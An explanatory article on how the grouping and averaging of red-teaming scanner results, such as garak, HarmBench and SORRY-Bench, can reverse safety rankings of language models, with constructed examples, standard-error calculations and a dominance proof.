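# How the structure of a vulnerability taxonomy can distort safety comparisons between AI models

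## How a safety scan becomes a model ranking

A vulnerability scanner for language models sends a model many test prompts, checks each response for a particular kind of failure and reports how often the model failed. One scan can produce thousands of results, so the scanner sorts them into categories such as jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model drop its restrictions), data leakage and toxic text. These categories form a taxonomy, often with several levels. The scanner or its user then averages the results within and across categories, and readers compare the averages to decide which model is safer. People choose the categories and how to average the results, and a different choice can reverse the order of two models even if their responses stay the same.

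The open-source scanner garak (Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit) is convenient to follow from start to finish because its code and default settings are public. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *garak* as a tool for red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. It now has more than 190 sets of tests. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compared garak with Giskard, Microsoft's PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval, and found that all four pair a component that attacks the model with one that judges the response.

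### From a prompt to a failure rate

A garak scan consists of probes, each a set of test prompts aimed at one kind of failure. Probes vary widely in size, and Derczynski and colleagues put the upper end at thousands of prompts per run. For probes that can adjust their own size, garak has a default ceiling of 256 prompts, which the user can change. The number of prompts for each kind of failure is therefore set before testing starts, and nothing requires that number to reflect how much the failure matters.

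By default, garak sends each prompt to the model five times because the model can answer differently each time. In garak's *attempt* module, a single record holds the prompt, all its responses and, later, their scores.

A detector then gives each response a score between 0 and 1, and a separate component, the evaluator, turns that score into a verdict. Some detectors search for tell-tale words, while others are classifiers, smaller models trained to recognise toxic text, for example. A probe's author also chooses the detectors that suit it, and garak normally reads them from the probe. Under the default rule in garak's *Scan evaluation* guide, a score of 0.5 or higher is a "hit", meaning that the attack worked and the model failed. The user can also change this threshold. Detectors make mistakes, and for garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* the maintainers test them against responses that people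 and other models have already labelled.

The failure rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of responses that the detector judges to be failures. The pass rate is one minus the failure rate. garak's *Reading the results* describes a profanity probe that collected 20 responses from GPT-2. One keyword detector flagged none of them, while another, which looks for a different class of insult, flagged 3 of the same 20, for a failure rate of 15%. A single probe can therefore have more than one failure rate, and someone has to decide which one to use.

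Evaluators can also choose how to calculate the failure rate. Suppose a model fails on one of its five responses to every prompt. Its failure rate is 20% if they count failed responses, but 100% if they count a prompt as failed when any of its five responses fails. garak's *Reporting* guide includes both figures, on the reasoning that an attacker can keep retrying and needs to succeed only once. That is a good reason to look at the per-prompt figure, at least where an attacker can retry freely.

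By this point, garak has written every prompt, response and detector score to a file, and the remaining steps are arithmetic on that file. Anyone who has it can regroup the results or change the formula without sending the model another prompt.

### From failure rates to a rank

Someone must decide how to group probes into categories. garak sorts its probes into modules by the kind of weakness they test for. Each probe also carries labels from several outside taxonomies, and a user can ask for a report grouped by one of those instead, such as the Top 10 list of language-model risks from OWASP, a software-security non-profit. Derczynski and colleagues point out that the choice of grouping changes the top-level results and the concentrations of failure, and they advise users to pick a taxonomy that fits the setting where the model will be used.

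The boundaries between categories are not obvious even to specialists. In the 2024 paper, Derczynski and colleagues listed a well-known family of persona jailbreaks, which ask the model to play a character without restrictions, among the options for testing prompt injection. The current overview of garak puts the same family under jailbreaks and lists prompt injection separately. Both placements are reasonable, but a model that is weak against persona prompts would appear vulnerable to prompt injection under the first and to jailbreaks under the second.

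A category with several probes also needs a formula to combine their results into one score. garak offers six formulas, including the mean, and uses the minimum by default.

The last calculation combines everything into an overall score. In garak, this score is optional and ranges from 1.0 to 5.0, and the maintainers have given some probes more weight than others. Sorting the models by this score produces the ranking.

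garak's developers are wary of this last step. Derczynski and colleagues wrote that it would be "pointless to attempt to treat garak results as a benchmark", because users customise each run and a failure that matters in one setting may not matter in another. Yet the design criteria in garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*, the guide to the overall score, include comparison between different systems. The maintainers permit that comparison only between runs with the same version and configuration of garak, and they tell users never to rely on the score in place of the full report. Their rule removes one source of trouble, since two models in the same run face the same probes under the same formula. It cannot show whether the two models would keep their order under another formula that is just as sensible.

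### Two averages and the weight of a probe

The pooled average, or micro-average, is the number of failures divided by the number of tests over the whole scan, so categories with more tests count for more. The category average, or macro-average, is the unweighted mean of the category scores, so a category with 40 tests counts for as much as one with 4,000.

In the evaluation tool lm-evaluation-harness, one setting determines whether scores are combined by pooled average or category average. *Groups & Benchmarks* uses the example of MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with 57 subjects. The default is the pooled average, which gives a subject with 200 questions four times the influence of a subject with 50. The category average gives the two equal influence.

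A pooled average also depends on what counts as one "test". In one of garak's summary tables, each detector's judgment of a response counts as one test, so a response judged by three detectors is counted three times.

On real scans the two averages can differ widely. To compare four scanners, Brokman and colleagues sorted the scanners' attacks into five broad categories of their own. Attacks from one scanner, garak, fell into four of these, which held between 41 and 2,852 prompts each. OpenAI's GPT-4o had failure rates from 11% to 65% across the four categories, with the lowest rate in the largest category. Its pooled average, which weights these rates by prompt count, is about 24%, while its category average, their plain mean, is about 45%. For Meta's LLaMA 3 8B, the two averages are about 26% and 35%. GPT-4o therefore looks slightly safer on the pooled average and clearly less safe on the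 category average, so the choice of average decides the ranking in these published results. It remains unclear which model was really safer, because the pooled gap is under three percentage points and Brokman and colleagues estimated the margin of error of garak's detectors at 10% or more in three of the four categories.

Once a scan has more than a few categories, it helps to know how much each probe contributes to the final number. Call this the probe's effective weight: the share of the overall score that the probe in fact determines, whatever weights anyone intended. Suppose that

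- each category $c$ has a weight $w_c$, and the weights add up to 1;
- category $c$ contains $n_c$ probes, and its score is the plain mean of their failure rates $f_p$;
- the overall score $S$ is the weighted mean of the category scores.

Writing this out and then collecting the terms that belong to each probe gives

$$S=\sum_c w_c\,\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{p\in c} f_p=\sum_p f_p\left(\sum_{c\ni p}\frac{w_c}{n_c}\right)$$

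The bracket on the right is the effective weight of probe $p$:

$$e_p=\sum_{c\ni p}\frac{w_c}{n_c}$$

Each category divides its weight equally among its probes, and a probe's effective weight is the sum of its shares from every category that contains it. The effective weights of all the probes add up to 1 because each category distributes its whole weight.

In a taxonomy with four equally weighted categories, a probe that has a category to itself has an effective weight of 1/4. A probe that shares its category with four others has an effective weight of 1/20, a fifth as much. If that second probe also shares another category with one other probe, it gains 1/8, for a total of 0.175.

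These numbers take effect even if nobody chooses them. Whoever writes the taxonomy decides which categories contain a given probe, and the designer of the score sets $w_c$, but $n_c$ depends on how many probes people have written so far. When a contributor adds a fifth probe to a category, the effective weight that each existing probe gets from that category drops from $w_c/4$ to $w_c/5$.

The formula holds only when both steps use means. In a pooled average, a probe's effective weight is its share of all the tests. If the category score is a minimum, no probe has a fixed weight, because the score is whichever probe result is worst.

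### A constructed example

The figures below are invented for three hypothetical models, with round numbers so that readers can check the calculations by hand. Each model answers each prompt once, and a single detector judges each response without error.

| Probe (constructed data) | Prompts | Model A: failure rate | Model B: failure rate | Model C: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 Persona jailbreak | 400 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
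| P2 Encoding jailbreak | 200 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| P3 Prompt injection | 100 | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| P4 Data leakage | 100 | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| P5 Toxic text | 100 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| P6 Malware | 100 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

P2 covers encoded requests, and P3 covers instructions that try to override the ones the model is supposed to follow. P4 tests whether the model reveals information it should keep private, and P6 tests whether it agrees to write malware. Classifying P2 as a jailbreak is a choice, since garak puts its own encoding probes under prompt injection.

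Model A fails less often than Model B on the two jailbreak probes, more often on P3, P4 and P5, and equally often on P6. Any overall ranking of A and B therefore depends on how much weight each probe gets. Model C is a fixed reference point because it fails 20% of the time on every probe, so its weighted average is always 20%, while the averages for A and B change with the weights.

### The older record in software security

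Ordinary software has had a public system for naming, sorting and rating flaws for much longer. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a list that gives each publicly known vulnerability in a particular product its own identifier. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the list dates from 1999. The MITRE corporation maintains it, and either MITRE or one of many authorised organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), assigns each identifier. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a hierarchy of the kinds of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. Examples in OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* include CWE-787, writing data outside the memory set aside for it, and CWE-89, letting a user's input alter a database command. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. A single flaw can have a CVE identifier,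 a CWE entry and a CVSS score.

Software vulnerability statistics have the same problem as model scans. People sort findings into a hierarchy of categories, attach numbers to them, and count or average the results to compare products, vendors or years. Each stage requires judgement. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, use public information to assign each vulnerability a category from a selected subset of CWE. An analyst with a different subset might put the same flaw in a different category, even though the code would be just as safe or dangerous as before.

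Software security's CVE list has more than 25 years of entries, and the categories have changed over that time. MITRE's *History* of CWE recounts that the CVE team's first groupings were good enough for the list itself but too rough for describing what commercial code-checking tools could do. With old records and successive classifications, researchers can see how a published ranking changes when the categories do, which is hard with model scanners because they are much newer. One important difference is that a scan divides failures by a known number of tests, while the CVE list contains only the flaws that somebody found and reported.

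## When categories hold unequal numbers of tests

In the constructed example, the persona jailbreak probe (P1) has 400 of the 1,000 prompts, so it carries 40% of the weight in the pooled average. Encoding jailbreaks (P2) carry 20%, and each of the other four probes carries 10%. The two jailbreak probes therefore carry 60% of the weight, although nobody decided that jailbreaks matter more than everything else combined. If each probe is its own category, the category average gives each one a sixth of the weight, and the jailbreak share drops to a third.

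| Constructed data | Pooled average | Category average |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18.0% | 23.3% |
| Model C | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Model B | 23.0% | 18.3% |

Model A's pooled average is its 180 failures divided by 1,000 prompts, while its category average is (10 + 10 + 40 + 40 + 20 + 20) ÷ 6. Model A is the safest and B the least safe on the pooled average, but the order is fully reversed on the category average.

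Which model looks safer depends on the number of jailbreak prompts. If the 400 prompts in P3 to P6 stay the same and there are $J$ jailbreak prompts, Model A fails on $0.1J + 120$ prompts and Model B on $0.3J + 50$. The two are equal at $J = 350$. The example has 600 jailbreak prompts, so A looks safer. If an engineer deleted 300 of them as near-duplicates, B would look safer, even though the remaining responses had not changed.

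### How uneven real test sets are

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to sort the prompts of ten earlier safety datasets into 44 topics. Fraud, system intrusion, sexual content and social stereotypes had far more than an even share of the prompts, and self-harm had about a third as many as fraud. Xie and colleagues argued that a failure on a neglected topic can be just as serious as one on a popular topic, so they built a benchmark with ten prompts for each topic. Many topics had fewer than ten left after they removed duplicates and poor prompts, so they wrote new ones. Because every topic has the same number of prompts, the pooled average equals the category average over topics.

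HarmBench, from the same year, is less even. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, collected 510 "behaviours", meaning harmful things that a model should refuse to do. There are 200 standard requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 requests that come with a passage of context and 110 that come with an image. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gives the number in each subject category for the 400 that use only text:

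| HarmBench text category | Behaviours | Share of a pooled average |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 25% |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 17% |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 65 | 16% |
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 56 | 14% |
| Harassment | 25 | 6% |
| General harm | 22 | 6% |

Reproducing song lyrics and books therefore has four times the pooled weight of harassment, and nearly twice that of chemical and biological harm. The copyright group also uses a different detector, which counts a failure only if the response closely matches the protected text, whereas on the other behaviours a model fails if it clearly tries to do the harmful task, even if it does it badly. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models failed more often on copyright and suspected that smaller ones were unable to reproduce the works. If so, a quarter of the pooled text score partly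 reflects what a model has memorised, and a small model can look safer because it has memorised less. Zhang found that the wording of the judge's instructions affects the measured failure rate more for copyright than for any other category.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, which covers 81 models, lists the older benchmark's text items as saturated when models receive the requests directly. More recent benchmarks are larger, but their categories are no more equal in size. *SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used a team of AI agents to build a benchmark of 23,446 prompts in four days. It has 7,552 prompts on toxicity and 5,977 on malicious use, but 1,183 on socioeconomic harm and 1,069 on child and sexual content.

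Zhu and colleagues rank models by the category average over their seven categories. They also publish the prompt counts and the failure rate in each category, which is enough to work out the pooled average. Three models that are neighbours in their ranking come out in reverse:

| Model | Category average, as published | Pooled average, from the prompt counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.8% | 16.0% |
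| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.1% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.2% | 14.3% |

Most of the change comes from toxicity, which has a seventh of the weight in the category average and almost a third in the pooled average. Gemma fails on 7% of the toxicity prompts and Gemini on 15%. The six safest of the 20 models in the published table rank in the same order under both averages.

Other test sets also show a mixture of stable and reversed rankings. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiagSafe, which has 3,489 prompts in eleven top-level categories, and reports an overall unsafe rate for each of eleven models. The plain mean of the eleven category rates differs from the overall rate by up to 1.5 percentage points but ranks the models in the same order. *HINTBench* (2026), which tests whether models can spot risks in records of AI agents at work, had 400 unsafe records and 136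 safe ones. A rerun with 136 of each, repeated for five random draws, left the ranking largely unchanged.

Rankings stay the same after reweighting when the gaps between models are wide or when the models have similar strengths and weaknesses. In DiagSafe, Qwen3.6-27B has a lower unsafe rate than Llama 3.1 8B in all eleven categories, so no choice of category weights could reverse their order.

Li and colleagues also tested some newer models, and here the weights do matter. DiagSafe has two parts: DiagBase, with 2,401 direct requests and familiar jailbreaks, and DiagAttack, with 1,088 prompts that hide a harmful request inside a complicated writing or analysis task. Hy4-Preview failed on 3.9% of DiagBase and 30.6% of DiagAttack, while GLM-5.3 failed on 9.5% and 20.9%. Overall, Hy4-Preview looks safer, at 11.9% against 13.1%. If the two parts count equally, GLM-5.3 looks safer, at about 15%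 against 17%. (GLM-5.3 ran with some reasoning because its reasoning mode cannot be turned off. That makes the comparison less clean, but it affects both averages.)

The size of DiagAttack was largely a by-product of how Li and colleagues made it. Their pipeline accepted 1,566 attack prompts, and filtering and translation reduced these to 1,088. If roughly 1,400 had remained, GLM-5.3 would have had the lower pooled average, assuming the published failure rates.

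### The statistical cost of equal weights

Equal weights usually make a score less precise, because they give more influence to small categories, whose failure rates are noisy. The standard error measures this noise. It is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that a very large number of similar prompts would give. If category $c$ has weight $w_c$, $n_c$ independent prompts and failure rate $f_c$, the standard error of the overall score is

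$$SE=\sqrt{\sum_c w_c^2\,\frac{f_c(1-f_c)}{n_c}}$$

For Model A, $f(1-f)$ is 0.09 on P1 and P2, 0.24 on P3 and P4, and 0.16 on P5 and P6. In the pooled average each weight is $n_c/1000$, so

$$SE_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{\sqrt{400(0.09)+200(0.09)+200(0.24)+200(0.16)}}{1000}=\frac{\sqrt{134}}{1000}\approx 0.012$$

In the category average each weight is 1/6, so

$$SE_{\text{category}}=\frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{400}+\frac{0.09}{200}+\frac{2(0.24)}{100}+\frac{2(0.16)}{100}}=\frac{\sqrt{0.008675}}{6}\approx 0.016$$

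The standard error rises from about 1.2 percentage points to 1.6. The scan would need about 1.8 times as many prompts, in the same mix, to bring it back to about 1.2.

The four probes with 100 prompts each account for 92% of the variance under the last square root, so collecting ten times as many P1 prompts would barely reduce the category average's standard error. Dividing the same 1,000 prompts equally among the six probes would reduce it to 1.3 points, close to the pooled figure. Much of the added error therefore comes from putting many prompts in probes where each prompt has little weight. A designer who plans to weight probes equally can avoid this by collecting equal numbers of prompts. The added error also depends on the model. Model B's standard error is about 1.3 points under both averages because it seldom fails on most of the small probes.

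The two averages measure different things, so more data would not make them agree. With a million prompts in the same proportions, Model A would still score 18% on one and 23.3% on the other. The reversal in the example is not due to chance either. Models A and B are five points apart under either average, and the standard error of that difference is 1.7 points for the pooled average and 2.0 points for the average by category. Both gaps are more than twice their standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance, so an analyst could report a significant result in favour of either model.

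The same formula gives a more lopsided result for SafetyFlow's figures. Gemma's lead over Gemini on the pooled average is about five standard errors, while Gemini's lead on the category average is less than one, so only the pooled average shows a clear difference between the two models.

These calculations treat every prompt as independent evidence, which often overstates how much evidence there is. Many jailbreak prompts reuse a template, and a model that fails on one is likely to fail on the others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) compares the simple standard error with one that allows for such clusters of related questions, and finds that on real evaluations the clustered error can be more than three times as large. A probe with 400 variations on a few templates may therefore contain much less information than 400 independent prompts would, but a pooled average still gives it the weight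 of all 400.

### Why small categories produce noisy ranks

If a model fails 20% of the time, the standard error of its measured failure rate is 2 percentage points with 400 prompts, 4 with 100, 8 with 25 (the size of HarmBench's harassment category) and almost 13 with 10. SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts, so its overall score has a standard error of about 2 points at the same failure rate. Each of its topics has ten prompts, so one response changes a topic's score by ten points.

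Suppose two models have true failure rates of 15% and 25% in some category. With ten independent prompts each, the safer model scores better only about 61% of the time. The two tie about 19% of the time, and the less safe model scores better in the remaining 20%. With 400 prompts, the less safe model would score better in fewer than one in a thousand scans. A leaderboard for a ten-prompt category is therefore mostly unreliable for models ten points apart, and averaging across categories carries some of that noise into the overall ranking.

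The usual error bars are also unreliable with so few prompts. If a model fails on none of ten prompts, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. But a model with a true failure rate of 20% would also have no failures about one time in nine. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using such error bars, which are based on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. Most categories in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have far fewer.

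### What each choice of weights assumes

The weights ought to depend on what the score is for. Suppose a company wants to estimate the harm a model would do in its product. Let $q_c$ be the share of harmful requests that fall in category $c$, and $h_c$ the harm from one failure there. The expected harm per harmful request is

$$H=\sum_c q_c\,h_c\,f_c$$

so each category should have a weight proportional to $q_c h_c$, its frequency times its severity. The pooled average matches this if the test set happens to have prompts in the same proportions. The category average matches it if frequency times severity is the same for every category.

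A pooled average is easy to explain and usually has the smaller standard error. *ARFBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about software incidents, makes a similar case for plain accuracy, because a score that weights all classes of answer equally can depend heavily on the rare classes and is harder to interpret. Pooling, the default in the lm-evaluation-harness, has the same effect as joining all the subtasks into one dataset, so moving a probe to another category does not change the score. However, people often write prompts for reasons unrelated to risk, and a family of jailbreaks that a program can generate by the thousand will dominate the score.

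Weighting categories equally prevents the largest ones from dominating the average. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), which evaluates filters for unsafe prompts, gives 15 threat domains equal weight in its average and recommends this for tracking rare but critical threats. The argument is strong when a category is small because its prompts are difficult or unpleasant to write, but weaker when the problem itself is minor, and equal weights cannot distinguish the two cases. Equal weighting also assumes that the taxonomy divides the subject into parts of similar importance, which is even harder to achieve when categories have subcategories.

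A large gap between the two averages suggests that performance is uneven across datasets. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) reports both averages for this reason in its evaluation of a malicious-prompt detector on 16 datasets.

Severity weights account for some failures being much worse than others, which neither average does. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades how harmful a model's failures are as well as how often they occur, since a vague answer to a dangerous question does less damage than a usable one. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific risks, multiplies the score of each harmful response by a hazard level from 1 to 5. Such weights depend on people agreeing how many mild failures are as bad as one severe failure, and the published ratios vary widely. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24.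 These weights came from a search for values that kept the model ranking stable. That stability is useful, but it isn't evidence that a severe medical error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) used a much flatter scale. They measured bias with twelve datasets and weighted each 3, 2 or 1 according to the harm that bias could do in that setting, a classification they acknowledged is subjective. The severe group has six datasets and the other two have three each, so the groups' shares of the final score are 6:2:1, instead of the 3:2:1 that equal numbers would give. Unequal numbers of tests can change the balance between categories even when the weights are chosen deliberately.

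Mekky and colleagues report that their severity weights substantially change the ranking, with GPT-4.1 falling from second place. However, the "unweighted" scores they compare against are not the plain means of the dataset scores in the same table. Compared with a ranking by plain means, the weighted ranking swaps only two pairs of close neighbours: o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini near the top, and two small Llama models at the bottom. The weights therefore affect this study's ranking much less than the paper suggests.

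Weighting each category by how often it occurs in use is the natural choice for a company that knows what its users and attackers send. In the constructed example, if every failure does the same harm and the other four kinds of harmful request are equally common, Model A is safer than Model B when jailbreaks make up more than about 47% of harmful requests. The company can check that share in its own logs.

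Without such logs, one alternative is to count public incidents, but the counts then depend on who or what sorts the incidents into categories. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tested how much this matters by having four frontier models relabel a set of incidents. None beat the existing classifier, whose ranking of the risks had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from carefully checked labels. The sorting was therefore a fairly small source of error in that case. A larger problem is that incident records, like the CVE list, include only what people noticed and reported, and that attackers change their methods. A rare kind of attack may become more common once attackers learn that a model is weak against it.

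## The level of the hierarchy at which scores are averaged

Even if every category gets the same weight, the average score depends on what counts as one category. Two jailbreak probes can form two categories or one, and a taxonomy with several levels has a different list of categories at each level. Merging or splitting categories changes the weights of the probes inside them.

The table shows two ways of grouping the six probes in the constructed example. In both, a category's score is the unweighted mean of its probe scores, and the overall score is the unweighted mean of the category scores.

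| Constructed data | Jailbreaks (P1, P2), injection (P3), leakage (P4), harmful content (P5, P6) | Persona jailbreak (P1), encoding jailbreak (P2), other (P3 to P6) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 27.5% | 16.7% |
| Model C | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Model B | 16.3% | 24.2% |

With four categories, Model A scores (10 + 40 + 40 + 20) ÷ 4 = 27.5 and is the least safe. With three, it scores (10 + 10 + 30) ÷ 3 ≈ 16.7 and is the safest. The two jailbreak probes, on which A does well, have 25% of the weight in the first grouping and 67% in the second. Both groupings are plausible. A team that works mainly on jailbreaks could easily give each of the two probes its own category and put everything else under "other".

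### The weight of a leaf in a nested taxonomy

In a taxonomy with several levels, one natural method is to average level by level: the score of each category is the plain mean of the categories directly below it. Let $b(v)$ be the number of categories directly below category $v$. Then

$$S(v)=\frac{1}{b(v)}\sum_{u\text{ below }v}S(u)$$

Substituting this formula into itself, level after level, leaves a weighted sum of leaf scores. If the path from the top of the taxonomy to leaf $\ell$ runs through $v_0, v_1, \dots, v_k=\ell$, the weight of the leaf is

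$$w_\ell=\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{1}{b(v_i)}$$

If every test has only one label, a leaf's weight is 1 divided at each level by the number of categories that share the same parent. A leaf therefore has a large weight if it and its ancestors have few siblings, whatever its subject.

*SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong et al., 2024) sorts about 21,000 harmful questions into 6 domains, 16 tasks and 66 categories. The domain of socioeconomic harms has two tasks, one of which contains only labour issues and trade affairs. If scores are averaged with equal weights at each level, trade affairs has a weight of 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/24 in the overall score. Theft is one of eight categories in one of the five tasks under malicious use, so its weight is 1/6 × 1/5 × 1/8 = 1/240.

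| SALAD-Bench category | Questions | Share of pooled average | Share of plain average over 66 categories | Share when averaging level by level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 964 | 4.5% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Self-harm | 388 | 1.8% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Biological and chemical harms | 201 | 0.9% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Trade affairs | 86 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 4.2% |

Averaging level by level gives trade affairs ten times the weight of theft and about six times the weight of biological and chemical harms. One question about trade affairs counts as much as 112 questions about theft. The benchmark's published ranking uses an overall safety rate and an Elo rating (a score built from pairwise comparisons), so these weights arise only if a user averages the scores level by level. The levels work well for finding weak spots behind a good overall rate, which is their purpose, but they may not make good weights.

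A larger taxonomy gives an even wider choice of levels. In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) trained a family of guardrail models, which screen prompts and responses for unsafe content, on a taxonomy with 16 top-level categories, 126 mid-level categories and 854 leaves.

| Opir top category | Share if top categories count equally | Share if middle categories count equally | Share if leaves count equally |
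|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, medical and environmental harm | 6.25% | 17.5% (22 of 126) | 20.7% (177 of 854) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 6.25% | 4.0% (5 of 126) | 3.5% (30 of 854) |

Averaging scores at the top level gives the two subjects equal weight, while averaging at the leaf level gives biological, medical and environmental harm almost six times the weight of the other. The number of leaves mostly reflects how finely someone chose to divide a subject. Two of the 16 top categories, "safe and benign" and "other or uncertain", are not harms. They help in training a filter, which needs examples of harmless text on sensitive subjects. But anyone who reused the taxonomy to score models, with equal weights at the top, would give those two categories an eighth of the total weight.

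### Reaching any weights by splitting

When each of the six probes is its own category, Model B looks safer than Model A, at 18.3% against 23.3%. Suppose a maintainer then splits the 400 persona prompts into four categories of 100, one for each type of persona. Four of the nine categories are now persona jailbreaks. Model A scores (4 × 10 + 130) ÷ 9 = 18.9% and Model B scores (4 × 30 + 80) ÷ 9 = 22.2%, so the order of all three models reverses. Three persona categories would be enough to put A ahead of B.

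This works for any leaf. If someone divides a leaf into parts of equal size, the mean of the parts' failure rates is exactly the leaf's original failure rate, however the prompts happen to fall. Only the weight changes. If leaf $i$ becomes $k_i$ parts, the plain average over all the parts gives it a weight of

$$w_i=\frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}$$

For a large total $K$, setting each $k_i$ to the whole number nearest $Kt_i$, but at least 1, approximates any desired weights $t_i$. A larger $K$ gives a closer approximation, but the number of prompts limits how far this can go, since a leaf with 100 prompts can have at most 100 parts. If every leaf is split into single prompts, the category average becomes the pooled average.

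So counting all categories equally barely restricts the weights if the same person also draws the categories. Averaging level by level partly limits this problem. In SALAD-Bench, adding a ninth category to the group that contains theft would lower the weight of theft from 1/240 to 1/270 but leave trade affairs at 1/24, whereas in a plain average over all 66 categories every existing weight would fall. However, averaging level by level lets whoever drew the top level fix the share of each domain.

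### Comparisons that no regrouping can reverse

Some comparisons survive any choice of weights. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the failure rates of two models in leaf $i$. With non-negative weights that add up to 1, the difference between their overall scores is

$$D(w)=\sum_i w_i\,(a_i-b_i)$$

The first model is at least as safe as the second under every such set of weights if and only if $a_i\le b_i$ for every leaf $i$.

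If no $a_i$ is larger than $b_i$, then no term in the sum is positive, so $D(w)\le 0$ for any choice of weights. Conversely, if the first model is worse in some leaf $j$, putting all the weight on that leaf gives $D(w)=a_j-b_j>0$, so the second model looks safer. If the first model is worse in no leaf and strictly better in at least one, it dominates the second and looks strictly safer whenever all the weights are positive.

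It is fair to object that nobody puts all the weight on one leaf, but the proof doesn't need anything so extreme. Let $d=a_j-b_j$ be the first model's deficit in leaf $j$, and let $M$ be its largest lead in any other leaf. Then

$$D(w)\ge w_j d-(1-w_j)M$$

which is positive whenever $w_j>M/(M+d)$. Model A trails Model B by 30 points on prompt injection and never leads by more than 20, so B looks safer whenever injection has more than 20/50, or 40%, of the weight, however the rest is divided. This is a guarantee for the worst case, and a much smaller weight is often enough.

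Every average of averages is a weighted average of the leaf scores, so the dominance result holds however the leaves are merged or nested. This includes roll-up, the practice in software security of counting a finding under a broader parent category. Dominance no longer holds if a leaf is split and the dominant model scores worse on one of the parts.

In the main DiagSafe results from Li and colleagues, dominance becomes rarer as categories get finer. The 11 models form 55 pairs. One model dominates the other in 37 pairs across the 11 top-level categories, but in only 24 pairs across the 34 second-level categories. A parent category can also hide differences between models. The unsafe rates of Kimi-K2.6, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for violent and illegal activities are within 0.3 percentage points of each other, but their rates in the subcategory that covers animal welfare differ by up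 to 8.3 points.

Noise explains at least some of the lost pairs. Qwen3.6-27B is safer than Gemma-4-31B in all 11 top-level categories, but not in every second-level category, because Gemma does slightly better on biological and chemical weapons. The difference is one response in each, judging by the number of prompts that the published rates imply. The deciding gap is no larger than two standard errors in any of the 13 lost pairs.

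Dominance across many small leaves is therefore a very demanding test. Even if one model had a true failure rate of 15% and another 25% on each of SORRY-Bench's 44 ten-prompt topics, the safer model would do at least as well as the other on every topic in fewer than one scan in ten thousand. A failure to find dominance at that level reflects the sample size more than the models.

### Duplicate categories and clones in voting theory

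Voting theorists have studied a similar problem with duplicate candidates. In 1987, Tideman proposed a condition called "independence of clones". A voting rule meets it if adding near-copies of a candidate cannot change the result, except that one copy may win in place of another. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) formally defines a set of candidates as clones if no voter ranks a candidate outside the set between any two of them.

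Familiar voting rules fail this test in opposite directions. In an example from *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), 62 voters prefer candidate *a* and 38 prefer *b*. If each voter names only a favourite, a second version of *a* can split the 62 votes and let *b* win. Copies help under the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot. Suppose the same 100 voters also rank a copy of *b*, all placing it just below *b*. Candidate *b* would lose 38 to 62 without the copy, but now wins with 38 × 2 + 62 × 1 = 138 points to *a*'s 62 × 2 = 124.

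*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) treats a benchmark's models as candidates and its tasks as voters. Splitting a category then means copying a voter, and Tideman's condition doesn't protect against this because it covers copied candidates. Voters in an election normally have equal votes, but the categories of a benchmark don't need to, so near-duplicate categories can share a single vote.

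Berriaud and Wattenhofer ask the designer to choose a measure of distance between tasks and then calculate weights from the distances. They require that

- every task gets some weight;
- tasks that are nearly identical get nearly equal weights;
- a small change to a task changes the weights only slightly;
- adding a near-copy of a task affects only the weights of tasks close to it.

They prove that such weights exist in Euclidean space and give a general way to construct them. Under such a scheme, the four persona categories would lie close together and share roughly the weight that one category had before.

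One of their examples shows why they had to give up a stricter condition. In it, one task stands apart and three others lie very close together, so those three should share half the weight. If two of the three are much closer to each other than to the third, treating those two as copies gives them 1/8 each and the third 1/4. If the three are evenly spaced, symmetry gives them 1/6 each. The three tasks can be arbitrarily close together in either arrangement, so moving them very slightly can change the weights a lot. A taxonomy designer faces the same choice when deciding whether to list three similar probes side by side or put two of them in a subcategory.

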